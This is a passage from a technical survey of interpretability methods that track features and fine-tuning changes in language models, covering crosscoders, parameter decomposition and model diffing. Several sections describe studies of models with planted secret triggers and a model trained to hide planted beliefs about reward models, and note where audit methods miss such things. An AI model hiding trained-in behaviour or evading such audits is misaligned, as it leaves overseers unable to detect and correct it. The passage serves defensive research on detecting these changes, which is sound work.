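A probe can only detect a property that researchers chose in advance. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to separate features in superposition, don't require that choice. The encoder multiplies a layer's activations by a matrix and sets all but the largest results to zero, leaving the strengths of the active features. The decoder has one vector per feature. It reconstructs the activations by multiplying each active feature's vector by its strength and adding the results. Researchers train the encoder and decoder together to make the reconstruction accurate with only a few active features per token. They then examine the texts that activate a feature most to work out what it represents.

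Sparse autoencoders also become less accurate as the model they were trained on keeps training, and they fail in much the same way when applied to a different model. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained autoencoders on one Pythia-70M model and applied them to others that had started from different random values. The reconstructions were worse than guessing the average activations every time. After McCann rotated the second model's activations to line up with the first's, the autoencoders explained a share of the variance within 2.5 percentage points of what they explained in their own model. McCann reports that rotation also accounts for the differences between checkpoints of a single training run.

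One remedy is to keep fine-tuning the autoencoder as the model changes. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) tested this on models that trained repeatedly on their own output, and the fine-tuning reversed most of the loss in reconstruction quality. But in some cases, classifiers that used only the top few features still did worse than before. So an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well even when its individual features have become less reliable.

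Another option is to train a new autoencoder at every checkpoint and match the features afterwards. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) warns that this is error-prone, because autoencoders trained from different random starting points learn partly different features. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024), Xu, Huang and colleagues reduced the problem by training the autoencoders in sequence, starting each from the weights of the one before.

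A crosscoder avoids the matching step by using a single set of features for all the checkpoints. Researchers first used crosscoders to follow features across the layers of one model, and Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, adapted them to training. They run the same text through every checkpoint $t$ and record the activations $a^t(x)$ for each token $x$. The crosscoder combines all of these into one list of feature strengths, $f(x)$, and then uses a separate decoder for each checkpoint to reconstruct that checkpoint's activations:

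$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t W^t_{\text{enc}}\,a^t(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat a^t(x) = W^t_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b^t_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets weak features to zero. Training minimises

$$\sum_t \big\|a^t(x)-\hat a^t(x)\big\|^2 + \lambda\sum_t\sum_i \Omega\Big(f_i(x)\,\big\|W^t_{\text{dec},i}\big\|\Big),$$

where $W^t_{\text{dec},i}$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$ at checkpoint $t$. The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using many features, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. The penalty includes the length of the decoder vector because the crosscoder could otherwise make $f_i$ tiny and the vector huge, which would give the same reconstruction at almost no cost. It also pushes the length towards zero at any checkpoint where the feature does not help with the reconstruction. The length therefore indicates how strongly the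 feature is present at each checkpoint.

In the example with two activations, suppose the plural feature has a strength of 2 for some token, and its decoder vectors at three checkpoints are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). The feature then adds (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 3) to the three reconstructions. The decoder vectors have lengths 0, 1 and 1.5, so the feature appears by the second checkpoint and contributes more at the third, although its direction has turned by 90 degrees.

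The feature strengths come from all the checkpoints together, so the late checkpoints help determine when a feature counts as active at the early ones. Ge and colleagues therefore checked the lengths of the feature vectors against probes fitted separately at each checkpoint. The longer a feature's vector was at a checkpoint, the more accurately a probe predicted from that checkpoint's activations whether the feature was active. The average correlation between length and probe error was −0.87.

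### When features form

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. They used 32 of the 154 public checkpoints, 20 of them from before step 10,000. Their largest crosscoder had 98,304 features and reconstructed the activations about as well as separate autoencoders did.

Most features followed one of two patterns. Some were present in the untrained network, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various times after that. Some of these grew abruptly and others gradually. Once formed, most lasted more than 60% of the checkpoints.

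The directions also changed most at around step 1,000. A typical feature's direction before that point was almost at right angles to its direction afterwards, and it then rotated more slowly. This may be why some probes from later in training keep working for so long. Pythia models of several sizes also began to score above chance on the easier benchmarks at about step 1,000. But the public checkpoints around that point are from steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, so researchers cannot tell from them how closely these changes coincided.

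Ge and colleagues conclude that training has two phases. In the first, which they call statistical learning, the model mainly learns how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. Its predictions soon matched these frequencies closely, and its loss approached the lowest value possible with this knowledge alone. In the second phase, feature learning, the model forms sparse features that reduce the loss further. The team found the same pattern in two more Pythia runs and in a GPT-2 model. The timing fits this account well, but a crosscoder can only show learning that takes the form of sparse features, so the model might learn more in the first phase than the crosscoder shows.

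More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31 in a sample of 100 features that a language model had scored for complexity.

To link features to performance, Ge and colleagues estimated how much each one contributed to the correct answer on several tasks. If $m$ is the score on a task, the contribution of feature $i$ is roughly

$$f_i(x)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i(x)},$$

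its strength multiplied by the slope of the score. One task was to choose the right verb after a phrase such as "The teachers near the desk". Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that mark phrases like "near the desk" and where they end. Different features contributed most at different stages of training. Removing a few dozen of the top features ruined performance, while keeping only those and removing the rest largely preserved it.

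The second half of this test failed on a harder task, in which the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing the top features still hurt performance a lot, but keeping only those features did not restore it, so the crosscoder had found only part of what the model needed for the task.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) compared two or three checkpoints at a time and measured how much each feature affected the model's performance at each one. A feature for the letters "man", as in "manned", had 52% of its total effect after 1 billion tokens of training, 1% after 4 billion and 46% after 286 billion. Other features began as detectors of particular word fragments and came to represent whole groups of words, such as nouns formed from verbs. This shift continued after the model's accuracy levelled off.

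### When a feature's birth date is misleading

Induction features, which help a model continue repeated text, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000 in Pythia-6.9B. That seems far too late, because Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that induction heads form in most Pythia models soon after 2 billion tokens, or about step 1,000.

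Part of the explanation may be that crosscoders sometimes split one concept into several features that take over from each other. Ge and colleagues found three features in Pythia-160M that all responded to long repeated passages, each present during a different part of training. Almost every checkpoint after step 2,000 had exactly one such feature, and larger crosscoders divided the same period among more of them. A feature can therefore seem new when the crosscoder has only switched to it from another, long after the model first represented the concept. Ge and colleagues consider such splitting rare and think it may reflect subtle changes in when the concept is active. Crosscoders are not unusual in this respect, since Barez and colleagues list splitting among the known problems of sparse autoencoders, along with duplicated features and results that vary between random starts.

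### Feature life histories

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, tracked features by what activates them. They trained separate autoencoders on four layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at seven checkpoints, from step 0 to step 143,000. They then matched features one to one between neighbouring checkpoints by comparing their activations on the same 20,000 tokens, accepting a match only if the correlation was at least 0.5. A feature without a match was counted as having just been born or just died.

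Only 51 features in the smaller model and 49 in the larger one persisted through at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. Of these, 37 in the smaller model and 29 in the larger one were already present at step 1,000, when the smaller model's loss was still above 5. Its loss at the end was about 2.9.

The researchers then removed all the persistent features from all four layers at once and measured the rise in loss. For comparison, they removed similar numbers of two other kinds of feature. They had arranged the features in a hierarchy, placing a broad feature above a narrower one if it was active on most of the same tokens.

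| Features removed | Rise in loss, Pythia-160M | Rise in loss, Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent features | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Less persistent features from the same level of the hierarchy | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Features at the bottom of the hierarchy | −0.01 | 0.24 |

The persistent features mattered most in both models. The evidence is weaker for the smaller model, where the uncertainty ranges of the first two results overlap (0.51 to 1.26 and 0.27 to 0.90). But in the larger model, removing features from the bottom of the hierarchy did more damage than removing the less persistent ones above them, so a feature's place in the hierarchy does not reliably indicate its importance.

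The important features were harder to interpret than the others. In the smaller model, 32 of the 51 persistent features had fairly clear meanings, such as words that introduce a contrast. Removing all 32 raised the loss by only 0.001, while removing the other 19 raised it by 0.91. Many of those 19 responded to fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, or to the symbol that software displays when it cannot decode a character.

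Stecher and colleagues conclude that early training determines what these features respond to, while the rest of training mainly adjusts their directions. When they replaced the final decoder vectors with the ones from step 1,000, the loss rose by 0.96 in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger one, slightly more than when they removed the features altogether. One would also expect this result from the correspondence problem, since an old vector points in the wrong direction for the later network. And the researchers selected features whose activations matched across checkpoints, so the stability of what activates them is partly due to that selection.

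A classifier could predict, though imprecisely, which features would persist from their activations at step 1,000. Given one feature that persisted and one that did not, it ranked them correctly about 80% of the time. Of the 37 features in the smaller model that it ranked most likely to persist, only 4 did, though that is still nine times as many as a random choice would find.

Finding an interpretable feature at one checkpoint is not enough to show that the model learned it. In Pythia-160M, the autoencoders found 3,327 active features at step 0, when the weights were still random, and 2,408 at the end of training. Even random weights give different tokens different activations, so an autoencoder can find patterns that come from the text rather than from training.

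A large drop in the number of active features can also be misleading. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active features in the smaller model's last instrumented layer fell from 612 to 39, while the model's loss continued to improve. The layer's activations had become concentrated in a few dimensions, and the autoencoder could no longer reconstruct them accurately. Replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction harmed the model more than replacing them with their average, and ten times as much autoencoder training barely helped. The activations had changed, but the model had not lost hundreds of concepts.

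### Is a feature present or in use?

Autoencoders and crosscoders learn to reproduce activations, but the network may barely use much of what they reproduce. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between what activations contain and what the network uses, in seven models at eight checkpoints each. They split the activations into components with four standard mathematical methods and looked for small sets that were enough for a particular purpose.

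Reconstructing the activations typically required keeping 73% of the components, counting partly retained ones as fractions, while preserving the model's predictions required only 6.6%. With this smaller set, accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points, but the reconstructed activations were about as far from the originals as the average activation would have been.

A dictionary can reconstruct most of the variation in a layer and still miss something small that the later layers depend on. It can also contain many features that hardly matter. Removal tests like those of Ge and Stecher are therefore more informative than decoder lengths alone.

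Despite their title, Bernas and colleagues do not say when any concept becomes sufficient. They used only one penalty strength for extra components and did not follow individual components from one checkpoint to the next. They found no common trend across models. In the Pythia models, the predictions made from the selected components differed more from the original predictions later in training, while in EuroBERT-210M they differed less.

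### What happens between checkpoints

Adding checkpoints to a crosscoder makes it much larger, because each one needs its own encoder and decoder. For Pythia-160M, whose layers have 768 activations per token, a crosscoder with 98,304 features and 32 checkpoints has about 4.8 billion parameters. That is 30 times as many as the model itself has, and the crosscoder covers only one layer. With half the checkpoints, Ge and colleagues saw nearly the same overall trends but with less precise timing.

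Individual predictions can change a lot between checkpoints. *LensLapse* (Okada, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) presents a free tool for browsing checkpoints in a web browser. The tool applies the model's output projection to the residual stream after each layer, a method known as the logit lens, and displays the token the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. Users move through the checkpoints with a slider. Every checkpoint of a model has the same vocabulary, so users can follow a token's probability without matching any features.

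For the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of", Pythia-70M first ranked "Tokyo" highest at step 8,000. It then ranked other tokens higher for most of steps 12,000 to 56,000, and "Tokyo" came first at only 10 of the 38 checkpoints. Someone who compared only step 8,000 with the final checkpoint would think the model had learned the fact once and kept it. Okada and colleagues caution that predictions from intermediate layers can be unreliable, and a concept that does not correspond to a token will not appear in these predictions.

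### The same ability with different parts

The parts can also change while the ability stays the same. Tigges and colleagues looked for the circuits behind four simple tasks at many checkpoints of Pythia models. One was completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. In Pythia-160M, an attention head in layer 4 began to copy the correct name to the output after about 4 billion tokens (step 1,900). It suddenly stopped at about 30 billion tokens (step 14,300), but the model's performance did not drop. Near the end of training, the main head for continuing sequences, such as "11" followed by "12", lost that role as a head in another layer became stronger at it.

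The researchers then tested whether the model's method had changed along with the heads. In the finished model, some heads detect that "John" has already appeared, others direct attention away from it, and a third group copies the remaining name. At each checkpoint after the circuit had formed, the researchers again identified the heads in these roles and measured how much of the relevant effect passed through each step. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. These shares did not change dramatically when heads swapped roles.

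This is good evidence that the method lasted longer than the heads that carried it out. But the researchers were checking for the method they had found in the finished model, so they could have missed another one operating alongside it. They studied only tasks that small models can do, and they think harder tasks, which a model could solve in more ways, may show different trends. It is also unclear how other heads compensate when one stops.

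A developer who monitored only the layer-4 head would have had a false alarm at step 14,300, and the answers alone would not have shown the change. To follow the mechanism, developers would have to identify the heads again at each checkpoint, as Tigges and colleagues did, and know beforehand which roles to look for.

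## Can weights, or changes in them, be turned into readable descriptions?

Crosscoders and searches for circuits describe a network's activations, but not the weights that produce them. Researchers have tried to make the weights readable in two ways. Some split one model's weights into parts that each do a small job. Others try to describe in words what changed between two models, usually the same model before and after fine-tuning.

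### Splitting a matrix into pieces

Researchers call the first approach parameter decomposition. In April 2026, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduced its most demanding version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). It writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices plus a remainder:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta.$$

Each piece $u_c v_c^\top$ has rank one, so it responds to a single input direction, $v_c$, and adds a multiple of a single direction, $u_c$, to the output. That multiple is the dot product of the incoming activations with $v_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ is the difference between the original matrix and the sum of the pieces, and training pushes it towards zero.

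The same matrix can be split in endlessly many ways. Here are two:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the activations that reach this matrix are always multiples of (1, 0) or of (0, 1). In the first split, each kind of input needs only one piece, because the other piece maps it to zero. In the second split, (0, 1) needs both pieces. VPD would choose the first split because it favors splits in which only a few pieces matter for any one input. Which split is better depends on the inputs, so the method needs data as well as the weights.

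The software trains a second network to give every piece an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every token. A piece with importance 1 has to stay, while removing some or all of a piece with importance 0 should leave the model's output unchanged. A penalty pushes all the importances down, so a piece should keep a high one only at tokens where removing it would change the output.

### Why any combination has to be removable

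Removing all the unimportant pieces at once is too easy a test. Suppose one piece adds 5 to the score of some token and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both could pass as unimportant, although removing either alone would change the score by 5. VPD therefore multiplies every piece by a number $m_c$ and requires nearly the same output for every permitted choice of these numbers:

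$$W' = \sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^\top, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1.$$

The requirement also rules out decompositions that match the model perfectly on the training data but reveal nothing about how it works. For example, one could invent a separate piece for each training example, built to give the right output on that example, and call all the other pieces unimportant there. This fails VPD's test because switching some of the other pieces back on would ruin the output.

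In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, nearly 9,800 of the pieces in use are unimportant at a typical token. The number of ways to keep or remove them is more than 2,900 digits long, so nobody can try every combination. Instead, the software tries random combinations and also searches for harmful ones. The search starts from some choice of $m_c$ and repeatedly adjusts it in whatever direction makes the output worse. Training then changes the pieces and their importances so that the output withstands these adjustments.

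Another penalty discourages pieces that are important on very many tokens. Without it, the method could merge two unrelated computations into one rank-one piece if they never happened on the same input. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a piece performed one computation when its reading was positive and another when it was negative. Cammarata counted the two signs of a neuron's activation separately for a similar reason.

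### From attribution to attack

The adversarial search is the newest part of a method that has changed quickly. In the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (January 2025), every component had as many parameters as the whole network, so 10,000 components for a network with 28 million parameters would require 280 billion numbers. A rank-one piece of a matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns requires only 3,840.

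*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) switched to rank-one pieces and dropped two other features of the first version. The first version had estimated each component's importance from gradients, which are often a poor guide to what happens when the component is removed, and it had required researchers to choose in advance how many components would be active on each input. The new version learned the importances and tested them with random removals. It recovered the known mechanisms in several toy networks, including two that had been too hard for the first version. In November 2025, *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* extended the new version to small transformers.

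Random removals can easily miss the few combinations that do serious damage, which is why the 2026 version searches for them.

### A small language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the embedding, and decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices. They allowed up to 38,912 pieces, but the method used only about 10,000. On average, 205 of these were important at each token.

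The researchers then measured how well the pieces could stand in for the original weights, leaving out the remainder $\Delta$. They also worked out how early in its own training the original model had reached the same loss:

| What they ran | Loss | Share of the original training compute that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
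| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Keeping only the important pieces raises the model's loss by 8.5%. That is about three times the 2.9% increase Tigges and colleagues allowed when they discarded weak neurons, although the models and the parts removed were different. A description based only on the important pieces therefore omits much of what the model learned in the last seven-eighths of its training.

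The attack results are worse. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, the divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83, so a token that the original model would choose typically got less than half as much probability. After 80 steps the divergence was 3.8, and after 320 it was 40, by which point the predictions had collapsed. The researchers do not want complete robustness, because a long enough search can add up many tiny effects that would never matter in practice. But they cannot say how much robustness is enough, and they think a better decomposition would resist longer attacks.

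The researchers compared VPD's pieces with transcoders, which are separate networks that imitate an MLP using a few active features at a time from a large set. When each method was trained in its usual way, VPD lost less accuracy for a given number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both methods on the same objective, but the transcoders then did badly on objectives they had not been trained on, and VPD did better.

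The researchers tested whether the pieces were interpretable by showing a language model several texts in which a piece was important and one in which it was not, then asking it to find the odd one out. VPD's pieces did about as well as ordinary transcoder features, as long as the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

VPD's clearest advantage over transcoders is that it seems to avoid feature splitting. As the researchers gave the transcoders room for more features, the number in use grew almost as fast as the capacity. When they raised VPD's capacity eightfold, the number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by a slightly stricter count. This suggests that the number reflects something about the model and not just VPD's capacity.

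The pieces also spanned multiple attention heads. One query piece and one key piece, both important at nearly every token, together directed attention to recent tokens in several heads of the same layer. Removing the query piece sharply reduced that attention, while removing other query pieces hardly affected it. Someone looking for a single previous-token head would have found one in this model, but would have missed that other heads also helped direct attention to recent tokens.

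### How the model predicts "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the pieces needed for this one prediction, again attacking the rest, and found 150.

The two strongest routes through these pieces are fairly easy to follow. In one, pieces in the first layer's MLP respond to "princess", and attention in the last layer carries the subject's gender to the position of "lost". Removing one piece at the end of this route made "his" the top prediction. The other route detects the verb and raises the score of pronouns that could follow it.

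When the researchers left out the attack, they needed only six pieces, almost exactly those on the two main routes. These gave "her" a probability of 0.895, well above the original model's. Like a retention test on an update, this shows that the six pieces are sufficient in one setting. But when the software partly restored the worst combination of other pieces, the probability fell below 0.0005, compared with 0.443 for the 150 pieces. The six pieces produce the right word largely because the pieces that would favor a different word are missing.

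Many studies of circuits keep a small set of parts and check that the output is preserved, so some of them probably have the same problem. The larger circuit is more trustworthy but much harder to read, and the researchers did not try to explain all 150 pieces. The connections they drew show how strongly one piece influences another on this sentence, but not how the network combines them.

Some of the structure carried over to a similar sentence, "The prince lost his crown". The search found 160 pieces for it, including 95 of the 150 from the first sentence at the same positions. The small circuit for "his" had no route specific to maleness. Its pieces responded in both male and female contexts, and when the researchers ran the princess sentence with only these pieces, the model predicted "his". The model apparently defaults to "his" unless something in the text indicates a woman.

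### Editing one piece by hand

A description of what a piece does implies what should happen if someone changes the piece. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a piece that is important mainly on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They kept its read direction and replaced its write direction with one that raises the score of the letter "o", to make the model turn every emoticon into a surprised face. The model did so with limited effects on other text, whereas putting "o" after every colon would have disrupted ordinary sentences.

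For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters to do the same. An adapter trained on only 10 examples disturbed nearby text less than the hand edit but disturbed other text more. One trained on 947 examples did better on both. The hand edit needed no training examples, but the researchers acknowledge picking a favourable case, in which a few pieces dealt almost exclusively with emoticons.

This is better evidence for a description than finding that a label fits some example texts, because the researchers predicted the effect of a change before making the change, though they have done this for only one behaviour.

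### Larger models and series of checkpoints

K2-Horizon's largest model has over 5,000 times as many parameters as the one that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. Their method, VPD, already works poorly on models much smaller than K2-Horizon's largest. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied VPD to one matrix in each of three models and ran the odd-one-out test with five texts, where guessing scores 0.20. VPD scored 0.37 on GPT-2 small, 0.20 on a model with 2 billion parameters and 0.22 on Qwen-3-8B.

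Their own method scored 0.68, 0.62 and 0.57. It learns features of the activations together with pieces of the matrix, and each piece has one feature that switches it on and off. It checks the result at the matrix's output instead of the model's final output. When they removed pieces linked to a chosen feature in Qwen-3-8B, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they removed random pieces. With VPD's pieces, the effect was no more concentrated than chance.

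The comparison puts VPD at some disadvantage, because VPD was designed to decompose a whole network at once. The new method also drops the objectives that make pieces removable in any combination, after they gave mixed or harmful results in tests. Its pieces are easier to read and edit, but they have not passed the test that showed the six-piece circuit to be incomplete. Cao and colleagues decomposed all the matrices together only in GPT-2 small, and this took 442,368 pieces.

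Decomposing less of a model also saves computation. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) looks only for the pieces that a model uses on a chosen set of texts.

No published study seems to have applied parameter decomposition to a series of checkpoints. Doing so could show which pieces an update had strengthened, redirected or created, because the pieces add up to the weights and changes in the pieces would add up to the weight difference. Researchers would first have to match the pieces of one checkpoint with those of the next, the problem that crosscoders were adapted to avoid. Cao and colleagues suggest comparing a fine-tuned model's pieces with those of the original, which they call parameter diffing, but leave it for later work.

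### Training a model to report its own changes

Researchers who want to know what fine-tuning did therefore usually try to describe the change as a whole. In October 2025, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, proposed to let the model do the describing. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, starts from one model and fine-tunes many copies of it, each in a known way. It then trains a single LoRA adapter $A$, a small set of extra weights, that can be added to any of the copies. If $M_i$ is a fine-tuned copy, $q$ is a question and $y_i$ is the correct answer for that copy, training minimises

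$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log P_{M_i + A}(y_i \mid q).$$

Every copy gets the same question, so the adapter can answer correctly only by using the differences in each copy's weights. Researchers then test whether it also works on copies that were not used to train it.

In the first experiment, each copy was trained to bring up a particular topic only after a secret trigger. One copy, for example, compared language models to basketball stars if the user's message began with a code starting with 432. The researchers made 4,760 copies with different topics, trained the adapter on 4,660 of them and tested it on the other 100 by asking "What topic were you trained on?" A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5.

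For a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, the average score was 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 when the same question was asked without it. A baseline in which another model read the copy's replies to 20 ordinary questions and guessed the topic scored 1.38. The adapter did about as well as this baseline did when every question began with the secret trigger, which a real investigator would not know. The adapter also scored above 4.5 when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code. It still worked on copies fine-tuned by changing all their weights instead of by adding a small adapter, though noticeably less well for this Qwen model.

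In the second experiment, each copy had learned 100 invented news stories that expanded on one headline, without ever seeing the headline. A new adapter had to state the headline. The researchers then gave each adapter the other one's task:

| | Copies with a hidden topic | Copies trained on news |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on news | 1.22 | 4.22 |
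| No adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each adapter was nearly useless outside its own task, so the adapters have evidently not learned to read weight differences in general. Goel and colleagues think larger and more varied training sets might help.

The adapters also could not name the triggers. When trained to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, they got 0 out of 100 right in each of five models. This may be a harder problem, since a network can detect a particular input without containing anything that would let it write that input down, just as a program can check a password without storing it in readable form. An investigator who learns the topic from an adapter may therefore still be unable to trigger the behaviour and confirm the report.

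### When a fluent report is wrong

Every copy in the first experiment had a hidden topic, so the adapter was never trained on a model without one. It would probably name a topic for any model. *Introspection Adapters* (April 2026) describes this failure in a related method. Its adapters generalised further, to models that other teams had trained in quite different ways, including some trained to resist questioning. But they had a high rate of false positives, tending to report the kinds of behaviour in their training set even for models that had none of them.

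A description of a network can sound informed even when little of it comes from the weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) tested a language model with no special training in reading weights. The model could do arithmetic on parts of another network's weights, but when it named that network's output classes, it seemed to rely largely on what it already knew about public datasets. If the network was trained on a well-known dataset, such a guess will often be right, and a test that scores only the answer would count it as a successful reading of the weights.

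Goel and colleagues give each copy of the model a different topic, which nobody could guess from general knowledge, so their high scores show that the adapter extracts information about the change, but not how it does so. The adapter alters the same model that it describes, and the researchers do not know whether it responds to the weights or to the activations that the changed weights produce.

Researchers can also interpret a weight difference without training a model to describe it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a method called Watch the Weights, which finds the directions that each layer's weight difference writes most strongly into the residual stream. The method monitors unusual activity along these directions while the model runs, so it can detect a trigger that nobody could have identified beforehand. On models with planted triggers, it stopped up to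 100% of the triggered requests with fewer than 1% false alarms.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Comparing activations turned out to be surprisingly effective too. In October 2025, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran an original model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 pieces of random web text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations in the middle layer:

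$$\bar\delta_j = \text{average of } \big(h^{\text{tuned}}_j - h^{\text{original}}_j\big).$$

The method, called the Activation Difference Lens, translates each $\bar\delta_j$ into a list of related tokens, partly with the logit lens. It also adds a multiple of $\bar\delta_j$ to the fine-tuned model's activations as the model generates text, which exaggerates whatever the difference represents. One model had acquired a preference for cats from fine-tuning only on sequences of numbers. When the researchers exaggerated the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model's response mentioned a cosy cat coffee.

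The tests covered 33 models in which researchers had planted false facts (20 models), a tendency to give harmful advice (6), a secret word (6) or a preference for cats (1). An AI agent received the results and could also ask the original and fine-tuned versions of each model five questions. It identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 questions but no results. For getting the details right, the first agent scored at least 4 out of 5 on 30% of the models, and the second on 1%.

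The researchers suspect that these traces are a kind of overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, the model can lower its loss by leaning towards cakes whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along $\bar\delta$ with the original model's. The loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three models, and the loss on ordinary web text fell in two of them, as the explanation predicts. In the third, the original and fine-tuned versions differed so much that swapping activations in almost any direction did harm.

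### Comparing output scores

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, published in August 2026, showed that investigators can do without the activations. Their method needs only the scores that each model gives to every possible next token. For a token $v$ after a text $x$, they calculate

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{tuned}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{original}}(x),$$

where $\ell$ is the score before the softmax. At each position they list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, and then count how often each token appears in these lists. Typical settings are 1,000 texts and 30 positions in each, which gives 30,000 lists. With a vocabulary as large as K2-Horizon's, a token would appear in about 12 of them by chance. If "cake" appears in thousands, the fine-tuning probably had something to do with cakes.

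Scores can reveal changes that rarely show up in the model's writing. Suppose that fine-tuning raises the probability of "cake" in some unrelated sentence from one in a million to one in 50,000. This 20-fold increase raises the word's score by about 3, which is easy to measure, but someone reading a thousand continuations of that sentence would probably not see the word.

The hardest test was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 52 planted beliefs about what reward models prefer, for example that they favour recipes containing chocolate. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs. Diff Mining produced tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs in a single pass, without questions about particular subjects. Among the most frequent tokens were "chocolate" and several forms of "AI", the subject the beliefs have in common.

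This would help an investigator, but a token is only a clue. "Kotlin" pointed to a belief that reward models penalise one feature of that programming language, which nobody could have worked out from the name alone. "Math" and "Tech" also counted as successes. The researchers could match such general words to a belief because they had the list of 52. An investigator without the list would have to guess which tokens mattered and what each one meant.

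The results also depended on which texts the researchers used. One planted belief was that reward models give higher scores to Spanish answers that mention a colour, and words for colours came up only with Spanish or multilingual text. School mathematics problems brought out a belief about expressing probabilities as odds. An investigator who finds nothing can therefore conclude only that nothing stood out on the texts they tried. Examining the weights avoids this limit in principle, because they contain the whole change whatever the input, but the methods that turn the change into words can also miss things, as their failure to name triggers shows.

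Some differences may not require such careful measurement. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe how two models' behaviour differed. This method did about as well as one based on sparse autoencoders and usually found more general differences. It is a sensible first step for finding changes that appear often in a model's answers, though it would probably miss a behaviour triggered only by a secret code.

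### From planted changes to ordinary training

Planted changes are useful for testing because the right answer is known, but they are also unusually easy to find. Minder and colleagues made them harder to find by mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data. One web document for every ten documents about the false facts was enough to weaken the traces considerably. At equal amounts, none of their agents could still reliably identify the subject, on average. Even with the weaker traces, the models' answers still largely reflected the false facts, except for a Llama model that also learned them less well.

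The traces were even weaker after more realistic training. Fine-tuning on a broad field left some traces, and the general training that turns a pretrained model into a chat assistant left few or none. When a model had been through both chat training and narrow fine-tuning, traces of the narrow subject hid everything else. Minder and colleagues conclude that narrowly fine-tuned models are poor stand-ins for ordinary fine-tuning, and that a method's success on them is little evidence that it could explain what chat training does.

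Diff Mining works better than the Activation Difference Lens on diluted data. In Kocher and colleagues' comparison, it found more relevant tokens and led to better-informed agents at every mixture up to two web documents per fine-tuning document. However, each model in this comparison had only one planted subject, while ordinary training changes many things at once. The researchers began to address this by grouping tokens whose scores tended to rise in the same contexts. For a model trained on false facts about both cakes and computer code, the method separated the two subjects fairly well. It also produced a group of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the artificial training documents.

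Another difficulty for methods that learn from labelled examples is that real developers may choose learning rates, data and training lengths unlike any in the examples. *WaXup* (2026) treats this as a central problem for models that report on their own fine-tuning. It is also hard to tell which method copes best. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, researchers had not compared weight-based methods with activation-based ones before November 2026, and the published success rates come from different tests.

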